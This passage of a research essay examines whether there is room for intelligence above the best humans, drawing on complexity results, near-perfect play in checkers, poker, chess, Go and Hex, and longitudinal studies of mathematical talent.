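steps, where O stands for a constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n the algorithm beats 2^(cn) however small c is. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof that a computer had checked. The result also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related claim about versions of the problem with longer conditions. Within a month, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported, there was a simpler refutation.

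The speed-up applies far beyond 3-SAT. Strassle (2026) showed in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* that if a standard model of a computer can check a guessed solution in t steps, a computer can find a solution without guessing in fewer than 2^(ct) steps, for any c above zero, once t is large enough. Arguments can therefore no longer assume that such searches must take fully exponential time. The case also illustrates Gwern's warning that conjectured limits may be false. Hundreds of studies had relied on this limit, although the computer scientist Ryan Williams had long doubted it.

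Much less has changed about how hard these problems are. Ignoring the constant, the new exponent is still 0.66n when n is 2^100, and it falls to 0.13n only when n reaches 2^10,000. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, is consistent with the new algorithms. The hypothesis allows the exponent to grow slightly more slowly than the length of the problem, but not as slowly as that length raised to a fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. If the hypothesis is true, many results that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold with slightly smaller exponents.

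The new algorithms are also useless in practice. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method overtakes the best older ones. Even with his improvements, and in a favourable case with as many conditions as variables, the problem needs about 2^420 conditions, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo told AFP that there would be no immediate consequences for almost all people, while Williams thought the result could make much more efficient computing possible.

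Pinker's argument about speed therefore still applies to blind searches of any realistic size. The larger question of whether P equals NP also remains open. P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n². NP is the class of problems whose solutions computers can check in polynomial time. The new algorithm for 3-SAT takes far longer than polynomial time, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026) points out.

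If P equals NP, 3-SAT and every other problem in NP have polynomial-time algorithms, but these might take n^100 steps and be too slow to use. If P doesn't equal NP, no person or machine will ever have a method that solves every case of 3-SAT in polynomial time, though one person or machine could still be much better than another at the cases that come up in practice.

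## How far are the best human players from perfect play?

Games are among the few activities where perfection can be defined exactly. In checkers, chess and Go, both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so every position is a win, a loss or a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A perfect player never makes a move that worsens that result. Researchers have worked out perfect play for some games and can compare people with it directly. For harder games, they can only compare people with programs that play much better, which gives a lower bound on how far people are from perfect play.

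Tic-tac-toe, Hutter's example of a low ceiling, is so simple that a careful adult plays it perfectly. Checkers is much harder, but its best human player still came close to perfect play.

### Checkers

Checkers has about 500 billion billion possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The proof combined two computer searches that ran for most of 18 years. One worked backwards from the end of the game and found the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. The other worked forwards from the opening until its lines of play reached those positions. Together they give a strategy that never loses, playing either side.

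Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player who ever lived, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. In 1992 he defended his world title against their program Chinook, winning four games, losing two and drawing 33. He lost almost as many games to Chinook in one match as he had lost to people in four decades. A mistake loses a game only if the opponent notices it, so he must have made some earlier mistakes that his human opponents missed. But most of the games against Chinook were draws, which suggests that his play was close to perfect.

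Human knowledge of checkers was also very good. Grandmasters had guessed for decades that the game was a draw. The researchers found only unimportant errors in published human analysis when they compared it with the main lines of their proof.

### Poker

Because poker players can't see each other's cards, perfect play in a two-player game means using a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, even an opponent who knows exactly how it works. The exploitability of any other strategy is the average amount it would lose per hand to the opponent best able to beat it.

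*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017; first published 2015) describes Cepheus, a near-perfect strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Cepheus would lose an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand against the strongest possible opponent.

"Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved" calls the game "essentially solved" because nobody could reliably detect the small flaw left in the computed strategy in a lifetime of play. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over all those hands has one of 5 ÷ √61,000,000, or about 0.0006. To be 95% confident of having found a flaw, the player would need to win an average of about 0.001 big blinds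 per hand.

An earlier program, Polaris, narrowly beat a group of professionals in 2008. It lost only 22 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus, but an opponent that exploited its weaknesses perfectly would have won 235 thousandths. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths, alternating between half a big blind and a whole one. Polaris was therefore able to beat professionals even though it could have lost almost a third as much per hand as a player who always folds.

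The professionals were about as strong as Polaris in that match, so they would probably also have lost only slowly to Cepheus. Nobody can calculate their exploitability, because that would require knowing what they would do with every possible hand. Whether they were close to perfect depends on whether we measure their losses to a perfect player or their potential losses to someone who knew all their weaknesses. The two measures can move in opposite directions. A 2009 program from the same research group did slightly better against Cepheus than the 2008 version, but its exploitability rose from 267 to 441.

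### Chess ratings

Chess is far from solved, so the evidence comes from ratings. The Elo system gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts their results. As Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If the stronger player leads by d points, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

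1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player's expected score is 64% with a lead of 100 Elo points, 91% with 400 and 99% with 800. Elo measures only relative strength, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predictions the same.

In April 2026 the chess engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero had ratings of 3,652 and 3,444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882. If engine and human ratings are on the same scale, Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in 100 games against Stockfish. The scales may not match, because engines now get their ratings by playing one another. Pohl (2026), who tests chess programs, calls his figures "Celo", for computer Elo, to avoid suggesting that they are on the human scale.

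Comparisons between programs avoid this difficulty. *PAWN* (2026) gives the original Stockfish an estimated rating of 2,747 and Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,692. The formula predicts that the original would score less than half a point in 100 games against Stockfish 18. The original already played very well, but it clearly left a great deal of room for improvement.

It is harder to tell how far Stockfish is from perfect play. Top engines with plenty of thinking time draw nearly all their games from the standard starting position, according to the Stockfish project's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In a tournament run by the hobbyist site SCCT (2025), 93% of the games were draws. Stockfish won the tournament with a score of 55%. It drew 91% of its 450 games, so it must have won all or nearly all of the others.

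Stockfish may therefore be close to the best possible results from the normal starting position. Most experts think perfect play from there leads to a draw, and even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who never makes a losing mistake. If a perfect player beat Stockfish once in ten games and drew the rest, it would score 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo points.

Draws can also hide differences in skill, because a player can often make several second-best moves and still draw. To tell the top engines apart, testers start games from positions that favour one side and have each engine play both sides. Engines are still improving. The Stockfish developers report that version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18 and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost.

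The top engines also have similar ratings. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists ten engines within 58 points of one another in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. The engines could be this close because they are near a ceiling, but also because they share methods. For example, Stockfish's developers train their network on positions scored by Leela.

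### Judging at a glance

A modern engine combines pattern recognition with search. A neural network estimates who is likely to win from a given position and, in some programs, which moves are promising. The search follows possible moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers can isolate the pattern recognition by turning off the search and playing the move the network rates highest.

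DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 Go program. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) did the same with AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and with Leela, comparing the networks alone with searches of 400 simulated lines per move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) tested a small chess network with up to 100,000 searches per move. AlphaZero and Leela played in the same tournament, so their ratings in the table can be compared with each other. The other two programs faced different opponents, so their ratings can be compared only within their own rows.

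| Program | Game | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 |
| Braun's program | Chess | 1,658 | 3,251 |

AlphaGo Zero's neural network played at roughly professional level without searching ahead. It was slightly weaker than the earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and much weaker than the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Adding search raised its Elo rating by 2,130 points.

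Ruoss and colleagues also tested how well a chess network could play without search after learning from a program that searches. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the value of every legal move, about 15 billion estimates in all. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these values, then played the move it rated highest. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people but only 2,299 against other programs. The version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates scored 2,711 in the same tournament, so the network had gained much, but not all, of the strength that search provides.

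Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) measured a successor on the same scale in *Chessformer*. It reached 2,374 when it chose a move directly from the current position, and 2,466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move. Even this network probably doesn't play as well as the best people. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that online ratings run higher than tournament ratings and that nobody has tested these networks in classical games, which allow much more thinking time. They prefer to describe the networks' level as "master" rather than "grandmaster". They also found that training such a network only on puzzles made it much better at puzzles but lowered its rating in games by about 260 points.

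Turning off the search may not remove all planning. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that one of Leela's networks represents future moves internally while choosing the next one. People who judge a position at a glance may also look a move or two ahead without noticing, so neither case is purely pattern recognition.

In chess, better pattern recognition still helps programs that are already far stronger than people. In September 2020 Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions, where it had previously relied on rules that people wrote. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the new version 168 points higher than its predecessor in fast games, 105 higher in long games and 90 higher in very long ones. Other changes contributed to the gain. But Monroe and colleagues isolated the network's effect more carefully, and found that another program, Leela, gained more than 100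 points when it switched to their design from an older network of about the same size.

### What each doubling of computation adds

Hex is useful for studying how returns change near a ceiling. Players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. An existing program played perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and measure how far below it each network was.

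Once the networks had passed the beginner stage, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, or roughly 150 per doubling. This continued until the best networks, each using a small search, were as good as the perfect player. After that, more training added nothing. The rising part of Jones's curve gave little sign that it was about to end, so steady gains don't show that a ceiling is far away.

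Jones compares the steady gains to a contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two wins two-thirds of the time. In Hex, doubling a program's training computation gave it roughly the same advantage. Perhaps more training gives a program more strategies to choose from, though Jones warns that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

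The training computation needed for perfect play increased sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that pattern continued, perfect play on a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much training computation as on a 9×9 board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later researchers found ratings also rose with the logarithm of training computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

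Training and search could partly replace each other. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. Chess engines show a similar trade-off. An undated test, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, found that Stockfish could match a top human player by examining fewer than 100,000 positions per move. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined at least 200 million.

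In chess, the returns to search seem to shrink. The table gives Braun's results and converts the gain from each tenfold increase into points per doubling.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

The drop from 141 to 57 is too large to be chance, but the drop from 57 to 41 could be, because each rating is uncertain by about 50 points. The two largest searches also explored several lines in parallel, which is faster but can lead to worse choices. The Stockfish test of more than 110,000 games showed the same general pattern, with the gain from each doubling shrinking until it was almost flat.

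Improvements to the engine itself also add less when it has more time. Between versions 12 and 18, Stockfish gained 227 rating points in fast games but only 135 in very long ones, according to the Computer Chess Index. The extra time probably prevents many of the mistakes that a better engine would avoid. The results are consistent with an approaching ceiling, but more frequent draws would also shrink the rating differences. Laskos guessed in *Doubling of time control* (2016) that extra time would stop helping at a rating of about 3,700 to 3,800, then withdrew some of the general claims behind such estimates.

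A plateau during training can also come from a limit of the network rather than of the game. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improved very little late in their training. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) suggests that much larger networks might have become stronger in the same training time, if Go and chess follow the same pattern as smaller games.

### Go and the attacks on KataGo

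Go players often measure a gap in strength by the number of handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. In 2018 the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then one of the best players in the world, and still won. Professionals now commonly put the gap between themselves and the best programs at two or three stones. Before AlphaGo, many had guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. Either the best programs are close to perfect, or professionals underestimated their own distance from perfect play.

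A weakness in these programs makes the first explanation less likely. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that this attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. In its most successful attack, it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo often fails to recognise the danger until it's too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

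KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: this one, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some worked against known attacks, but none withstood attackers trained specifically to beat them.

Like Polaris, KataGo can beat strong human players without being close to perfect. A perfect player would not have this weakness. KataGo would still beat people in almost any ordinary game, so the attacks don't show that people are closer to perfect overall. But people easily recognise a danger that KataGo misses, so it isn't better than they are in every position. Human champions may have serious weaknesses too, but no attacker has been able to look for them by playing millions of training games against a champion.

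### From games to other work

Games suit machines unusually well because the rules never change, the result is exact and a program can practise as much as its computers allow. Braun's program learned from 3.25 million games in two and a half days. A person who played ten games a day would need about 890 years to play that many.

Chess also has no irreducible error, since everything relevant is on the board. Bowling and colleagues quote John von Neumann's remark that "real life is not like that", because people bluff and have to guess one another's intentions. Machines can handle some hidden information, as Cepheus did, but they can't use facts that nobody has given them. We can therefore learn little from Stockfish's lead over Carlsen about how much better anyone could be at recommending a restaurant.

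Chess and Go are strong evidence against a common argument for a nearby ceiling, that the best people in a field must be near the limit because they have stopped getting much better. Chess and Go masters had exact feedback, strong rivals and centuries of literature, yet programs could still improve a great deal on their play. Checkers masters had similar advantages and left much less room for improvement. People in most other fields learn from slower and less reliable feedback, which may leave them even further from their limits. Such feedback also makes it harder for a machine to overtake them by practice alone. Mathematics is more like a game than most work is, because the rules of proof are fixed and a computer can check every step.

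## How widely do people differ in mathematical ability?

Mathematicians have no equivalent of the ratings that predict serious chess players' results against one another, so researchers who want to compare mathematical ability have tested people in their teens and tracked what they later achieved. Much of this research is about whether extra ability stops helping above some level. If it did, and many people had already reached that level, there would be less reason to expect much from a machine that went beyond it.

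Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, reports that people who believe in an IQ threshold usually put it at 120, which about one person in eleven exceeds. Lubinski and Benbow, in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, quote a similar claim from a 2005 letter to the journal Science, in which 79 academics saw little evidence that people with the very highest test scores had more successful scientific careers.

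### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

Much of the evidence against a threshold comes from a study that the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971 and that Lubinski and Benbow later directed. Ordinary school tests can't separate the strongest pupils, because those pupils all get nearly everything right. Stanley therefore gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an exam that American universities use to select students four or five years older. At that age, a mathematics score of about 390 out of 800 put a pupil in the top 1%, and about 700 put them in the top 0.01%. The researchers have since followed the participants, some for four decades.

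The table shows what the men in three groups had achieved by about age 33. It leaves out the women because the most selective group included only 24 of them. Children could also qualify for the first two groups with a high verbal score.

| Years tested | Lowest qualifying maths score | Average maths score | Any doctorate | Doctorate in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1974 | 390 | 537 | 26.2% | 0.4% |
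| 1976–1979 | 500 | 567 | 31.1% | 2.2% |
| 1980–1983 | 700 | 729 | 50.0% | 8.7% |

About 1% of Americans have a doctorate, which here includes degrees in law and medicine. Men in the most selective group were about twice as likely to have one as men in the least selective, and more than twenty times as likely to have one in mathematics. However, the groups grew up at different times and in different parts of the country. The first two had similar average scores, yet men in the second were five times as likely to take a doctorate in mathematics. Only about three men in the first group took one, so the comparison is very uncertain, but something other than the scores may also have made a difference.

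To avoid this problem, Lubinski, Benbow and Jonathan Wai compared participants within the first two groups. The quarter with the highest maths scores averaged 620, and the quarter with the lowest averaged 455. More than twenty years later, the top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a high income and a permanent post at one of the top 50 American universities. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports a similar pattern for more than 2,300 participants, using maths and verbal scores together. Even the bottom quarter of the top 1% did far better than the general population.

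The clearest result concerns academic jobs. Benbow and Lubinski (2009), in *Extending Sandra Scarr's Ideas About Development*, followed 2,409 participants for 25 years. Only 18 obtained tenure-track posts in science, engineering or mathematics at a top-50 university. Their maths scores at about age 13 averaged 697, and the lowest was 580, which was still above the scores of over 60% of participants. If score differences within the top 1% didn't matter, the chance that all 18 would come from the top 40% of participants would be less than one in ten million.

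*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tests whether high scorers achieve more simply because they get into better universities and benefit from their degrees. It compares 1,586 participants with others who had the same level of degree. The proportion with a patent or scientific publication rose with their score at age 13, whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate.

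### Why the threshold seemed plausible

A test with too low a maximum can make it look as if ability has stopped mattering. On the quantitative part of the GRE, the exam for American graduate schools, 30% of candidates in the early 2000s scored at least 700 out of 800. If a professor's applicants all have nearly perfect scores, the scores will hardly predict who does well, but differences that the exam can't measure may still matter. Even the SAT was too easy for two of the 18 academics, who had reached its maximum by the age of 13.

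Lubinski and Benbow argue that a fair test of the threshold idea needs an exam hard enough to separate people within the top 1%, a large sample, outcomes that are rare even among very able people, and enough years for those outcomes to occur. Their study meets all these conditions and gives good reason to reject a threshold at an IQ of 120 or at the top 1%.

It is harder to tell from the same results how much each further gain in ability is worth. Leading universities have a limited number of posts, so a candidate who is only slightly better may get the job and leave the runner-up with nothing. This affects patents less, because one person's invention doesn't usually stop someone else from inventing something different.

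Schooling may also explain part of the pattern. A reader of Stewart-Williams's article relayed the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of the participants in one of these studies had received some form of accelerated education. If so, acceleration alone can't explain why some achieved more than others, but the high scorers may have received more of it. Wai, Lubinski and colleagues (2010) examined how advanced schooling related to the later scientific careers of 1,467 participants, and Lubinski and Benbow conclude that enough advanced schooling improves the chances of an exceptional career. But keen pupils are also more likely to seek out extra classes, so the effects of schooling and motivation are hard to separate.

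Interests also affect who earns patents. For comparison, the researchers followed 714 graduate students from leading American departments of science, engineering and mathematics. About ten years later, 26.6% of those who replied had patents, compared with 19.0% of the people who had scored at least 700 in mathematics as children. The graduate students were already in fields that often lead to patents, while many of the high-scoring children had gone into medicine, law or other work.

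### Olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a similar comparison among even stronger students. Each country sends up to six teenagers, who try to solve six new problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the careers of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. The competitors' average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11.

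After controlling for country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical papers and 4.3% more citations. If these percentages compound, a contestant who scored 22 points more than another would on average have about 1.8 times as many papers and 2.5 times as many citations. This is partly because higher scorers were more likely to become mathematicians. Only 22% of contestants took a doctorate in mathematics, and each extra point raised the chance of doing so by about one percentage point. Points on the harder problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

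The differences were larger for the greatest achievements. Among people with doctorates in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely as graduates of the ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. But only 0.2% of contestants, roughly nine people, won the medal, so the exact ratio is very uncertain.

Contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that this gap in output is about as large as the one associated with scoring 12 points lower. Their explanations include weaker universities, financial pressure to take better-paid work, and the possibility that some contestants trained hard for the Olympiad mainly to get into a good university. Some of the variation in mathematical output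 therefore doesn't come from ability.

### Large differences in output, small differences in simple capacities

Research output varies widely, even among people with similar test scores. In the precocious-youth study, 176 of the 2,409 participants (about 7%) held all 817 patents, an average of more than four each. One member of a similar group at Duke University held 43 patents. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. AI Impacts also mentions a Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100.

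People differ much less in simple capacities that have a natural unit. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people in many such capacities and found that the best often did only two or three times as well. Most adults can repeat between five and nine digits after hearing them once. The fastest runners cover 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre ones, and a mile about four times as fast.

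Differences in learning speed can also be fairly small, at least among talented children. In summer courses, 12-year-olds who had scored 500 on one part of the SAT could learn a full high school course in three weeks. Those who had scored 700, who were about fifty times rarer, could learn at least twice as much in that time.

### How modest differences multiply

Shockley had an explanation for how people with similar basic capacities could produce such different amounts of research. To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up well, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. If output is the product of these eight factors, a scientist who is 50% better at each will produce

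1.5^8 ≈ 26

times as much. No single ability has to differ by anything like that amount.

The range across a whole population depends on whether the same people tend to be good at everything. Suppose that for each factor, the best person in a thousand is three times as good as the worst. If the same people came top and bottom on all eight, their output would differ by a factor of 3^8, or 6,561. But if the factors vary independently, someone who is outstanding at one will usually be closer to average at the others. If the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, the best person in a thousand then produces about

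3^√8 ≈ 22

times as much as the worst. The real figure probably lies between these extremes, because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others.

Shockley's model shows why researchers' output can vary much more widely than their underlying abilities. The model may not describe real research accurately, since a good collaborator can make up for bad writing.

### Inherited differences or trained intuition?

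Mathematicians often talk as if they differ enormously in ability. The 2022 Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin estimates that Terence Tao takes in new mathematical ideas at least ten times as fast as he does. The mathematician Bessis reports this remark in *Genes can't explain genius* and argues that inherited differences can't be the main cause of gaps that large. He thinks they come largely from habits of intuition that people train over many years.

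Bessis starts his argument from height, which depends on hundreds of genetic variants that each make a tiny difference. Many small, independent effects add up to a bell curve, with few people far from the average. Even the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, was only about 60% taller than average. Bessis argues that if mathematical talent is inherited in the same way, nobody should be ten times as good as another excellent mathematician.

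Bessis thinks talent is distributed more like wealth, because early success makes further success easier. He describes a game in which everyone starts with one dollar and each further dollar goes to a random player, whose chance of getting it is proportional to what they already have. The players end up very unequal even though none had an advantage at the start. He says this produces a Pareto distribution, the pattern found in large fortunes, but that happens only if new players keep joining. In a fixed group of 1,000 players, the richest ends up with about 7.5 times the average, which is large but not extraordinary.

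One of Bessis's readers replied that mathematics may require several abilities, each inherited much like height, that combine in some way other than simple addition, as in Shockley's model. Bessis had anticipated this objection. He thinks any mechanism strong enough to produce such extreme results would add so much random variation that genes would no longer explain most of the differences.

A calculation suggests that this doesn't have to happen. Suppose genes account for 80% of the variation in the logarithm of people's output, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The share of the variation in output itself that genes account for is then

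(e^(0.8s²) − 1) ÷ (e^(s²) − 1).

If s is 0.5, the best person in a thousand produces about 22 times as much as the worst, and genes still account for 78% of the variation. If s is 1.5, the best person in a thousand produces about 100 times as much as a typical person, and genes account for about 60%. So very large gaps in output can be mostly inherited, though this doesn't show that the gaps among mathematicians are.

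Bessis also points to his own career. As a doctoral student he was convinced he wasn't gifted enough for research in his field, but after working on his confidence and his ways of thinking, he proved a conjecture older than he was. His experience shows that someone's standing among mathematicians can change a great deal, but not how many others could have done the same.

### What twin and training studies can decide

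Twin studies try to measure the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who have nearly all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genetic variants that differ between people. In the simplest version, heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If IQ scores correlated at 0.75 for identical twins and 0.45 for fraternal twins, heritability would be 60%. This assumes that the environments of identical twins don't make them more alike than those of fraternal twins do, and that the effects of genes add up. The geneticist Alex Young told Bessis that he was very confident that the heritability of IQ lies between 30% and 70%.

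Even an exact figure for the heritability of IQ wouldn't settle the dispute about great mathematicians. Ten thousand pairs of twins would include only about two people from the top 0.01%, too few to compare. Heritability also depends on the environment, and it doesn't rule out large effects from training. If some children inherit a liking for numbers and therefore practise more, a twin study counts the results of that practice as genetic. Bessis could therefore be right that practice causes the gaps, even if people inherit differences in how much they want to practise.

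Experiments can measure the effect of training more directly. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) recruited 620 gifted students from 44 countries through national Olympiad organisations. They randomly assigned some to an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and gave the others an equivalent textbook and study plan. Students assigned to the course scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on the final exam on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile.

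Roughly half of the students given a place hardly took part, and only 15% stayed fully engaged to the end. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that full participation raised scores by about 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle to about the 75th percentile. Even very strong young mathematicians can therefore gain a lot from good teaching. Those who were better at the start gained more, so giving everyone the same course might widen the gaps. But their head start could have come from earlier training as well as inherited ability, and the experiment can't separate the two.

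Since both groups had good materials, the experiment also doesn't show how the students would compare with people who had never studied advanced mathematics. An 18-week course is too short to show what effect habits of intuition might have over twenty years. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign children very different mathematical upbringings and follow them into adulthood, and such a study is unlikely.

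### When is a problem hard?

People call a problem hard because very few of them can solve it, so only a few people will be able to solve the hardest problems whether the range of human ability is wide or narrow. This makes it circular to argue, as some people do, that the range must be enormous because the best mathematicians solve problems that nearly everyone else could never solve.

Suppose everyone's maximum lift were between 50 and 51 kilograms. Almost nobody could lift 50.99 kilograms, and the few who could might seem to belong to a different species, even though the strongest person could lift only 2% more than the weakest. Famous unsolved problems in mathematics are like that weight, because everyone who has tried to solve them has failed.

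Exam scores have a similar problem. In the Putnam competition, the ratio of the 100-point contestant's score to a score of zero is infinite. If the organisers had added 100 points' worth of questions that everyone could answer, the scores would have been 200 and 100, a ratio of two, although nobody's ability would have changed. The scores show who did better and can predict who will write more papers, but the ratio between two scores has no meaning apart from the exam.

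Measuring ability by time has the advantage that an hour is the same length for everyone, but a small difference in judgement can cause a large difference in speed. If two mathematicians try every combination in a ten-step problem, one who has to consider three options at each step will finish about 18 times as fast as one who has to consider four.

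## Does the spread among people show there is room above them?

Whatever causes the gaps between mathematicians, their brains are much alike. Healthy human brains have the same parts in the same places and differ only modestly in size. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) mentions a sample of 46 men in which the largest brain was about 1,500 cubic centimetres and the smallest about 1,050, a ratio of 1.4.

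The similarity between human brains is an argument that there is room above the best humans. If small differences between brains are enough to separate Terence Tao from someone who struggles with fractions, a few more such differences might produce someone far better than Tao. It would be a coincidence if the best brain alive were also at the limit of what any mind can do.

But a wide spread of skill doesn't always mean there is room above the best people. Checkers players' brains are as similar to one another as mathematicians' are, yet their skill ranges from hopeless to that of Marion Tinsley, who played almost perfectly and so left little room above him. To learn anything from the spread, we need to know what causes it and whether the limits on the best people would also apply to a machine.

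### Einstein and the village idiot

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a long line, with a mouse, a chimp, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end. He puts the two humans side by side because they have the same brain structures and perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while a chimp's brain differs far more from both of theirs.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky had reserved that end of the line for the planet-sized computers he had read about in science fiction at age twelve, though he admits that fiction isn't evidence.

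The two men may have had different measurements in mind. If the line measures how much a brain's design had to change, the village idiot and Einstein belong close together. If it measures what each can do in physics, the mouse, the chimp and the village idiot are all at zero, and Einstein is far above them.

Even with a fixed measurement, which of two gaps is larger can depend on whether we compare ratios or differences. Alexander considers the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for people. Chimps score five times as high as mice and people only three times as high as chimps, but the difference between chimps and mice is 2 points, while the difference between people and chimps is 5.

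None of this shows how far the line extends beyond Einstein. Yudkowsky argues that it extends a long way because the brain is badly suited to science. It evolved for hunting and for arguing over food, and even with trillions of synapses it struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. That is good evidence of room above people in arithmetic, where machines passed them long ago, but the brain may be better suited to other kinds of thinking.

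### Better copies of one design

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) imagines a yard of rocket cars that look almost identical. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely crawl because a part such as the fuel tank has broken. A mechanic might fix a slow one in an afternoon. But someone who has just built their first car, which goes two miles an hour, shouldn't expect it to match the rocket cars by evening, because even the broken rocket cars contain nearly all the design work. Grace suggests that the smartest people may simply have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else.

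Grace was arguing against the idea that AI must pass quickly through the human range because human brains are so similar. Her analogy also weakens the argument from coincidence. The fastest car in the yard may be the one with nothing wrong with it, and then it would be no coincidence that it is at the limit of its design. A commenter on her post thought the similarity of human brains does show that far better pattern recognition is possible. Grace replied that she expected AI far beyond human abilities, but didn't see how it followed from this argument.

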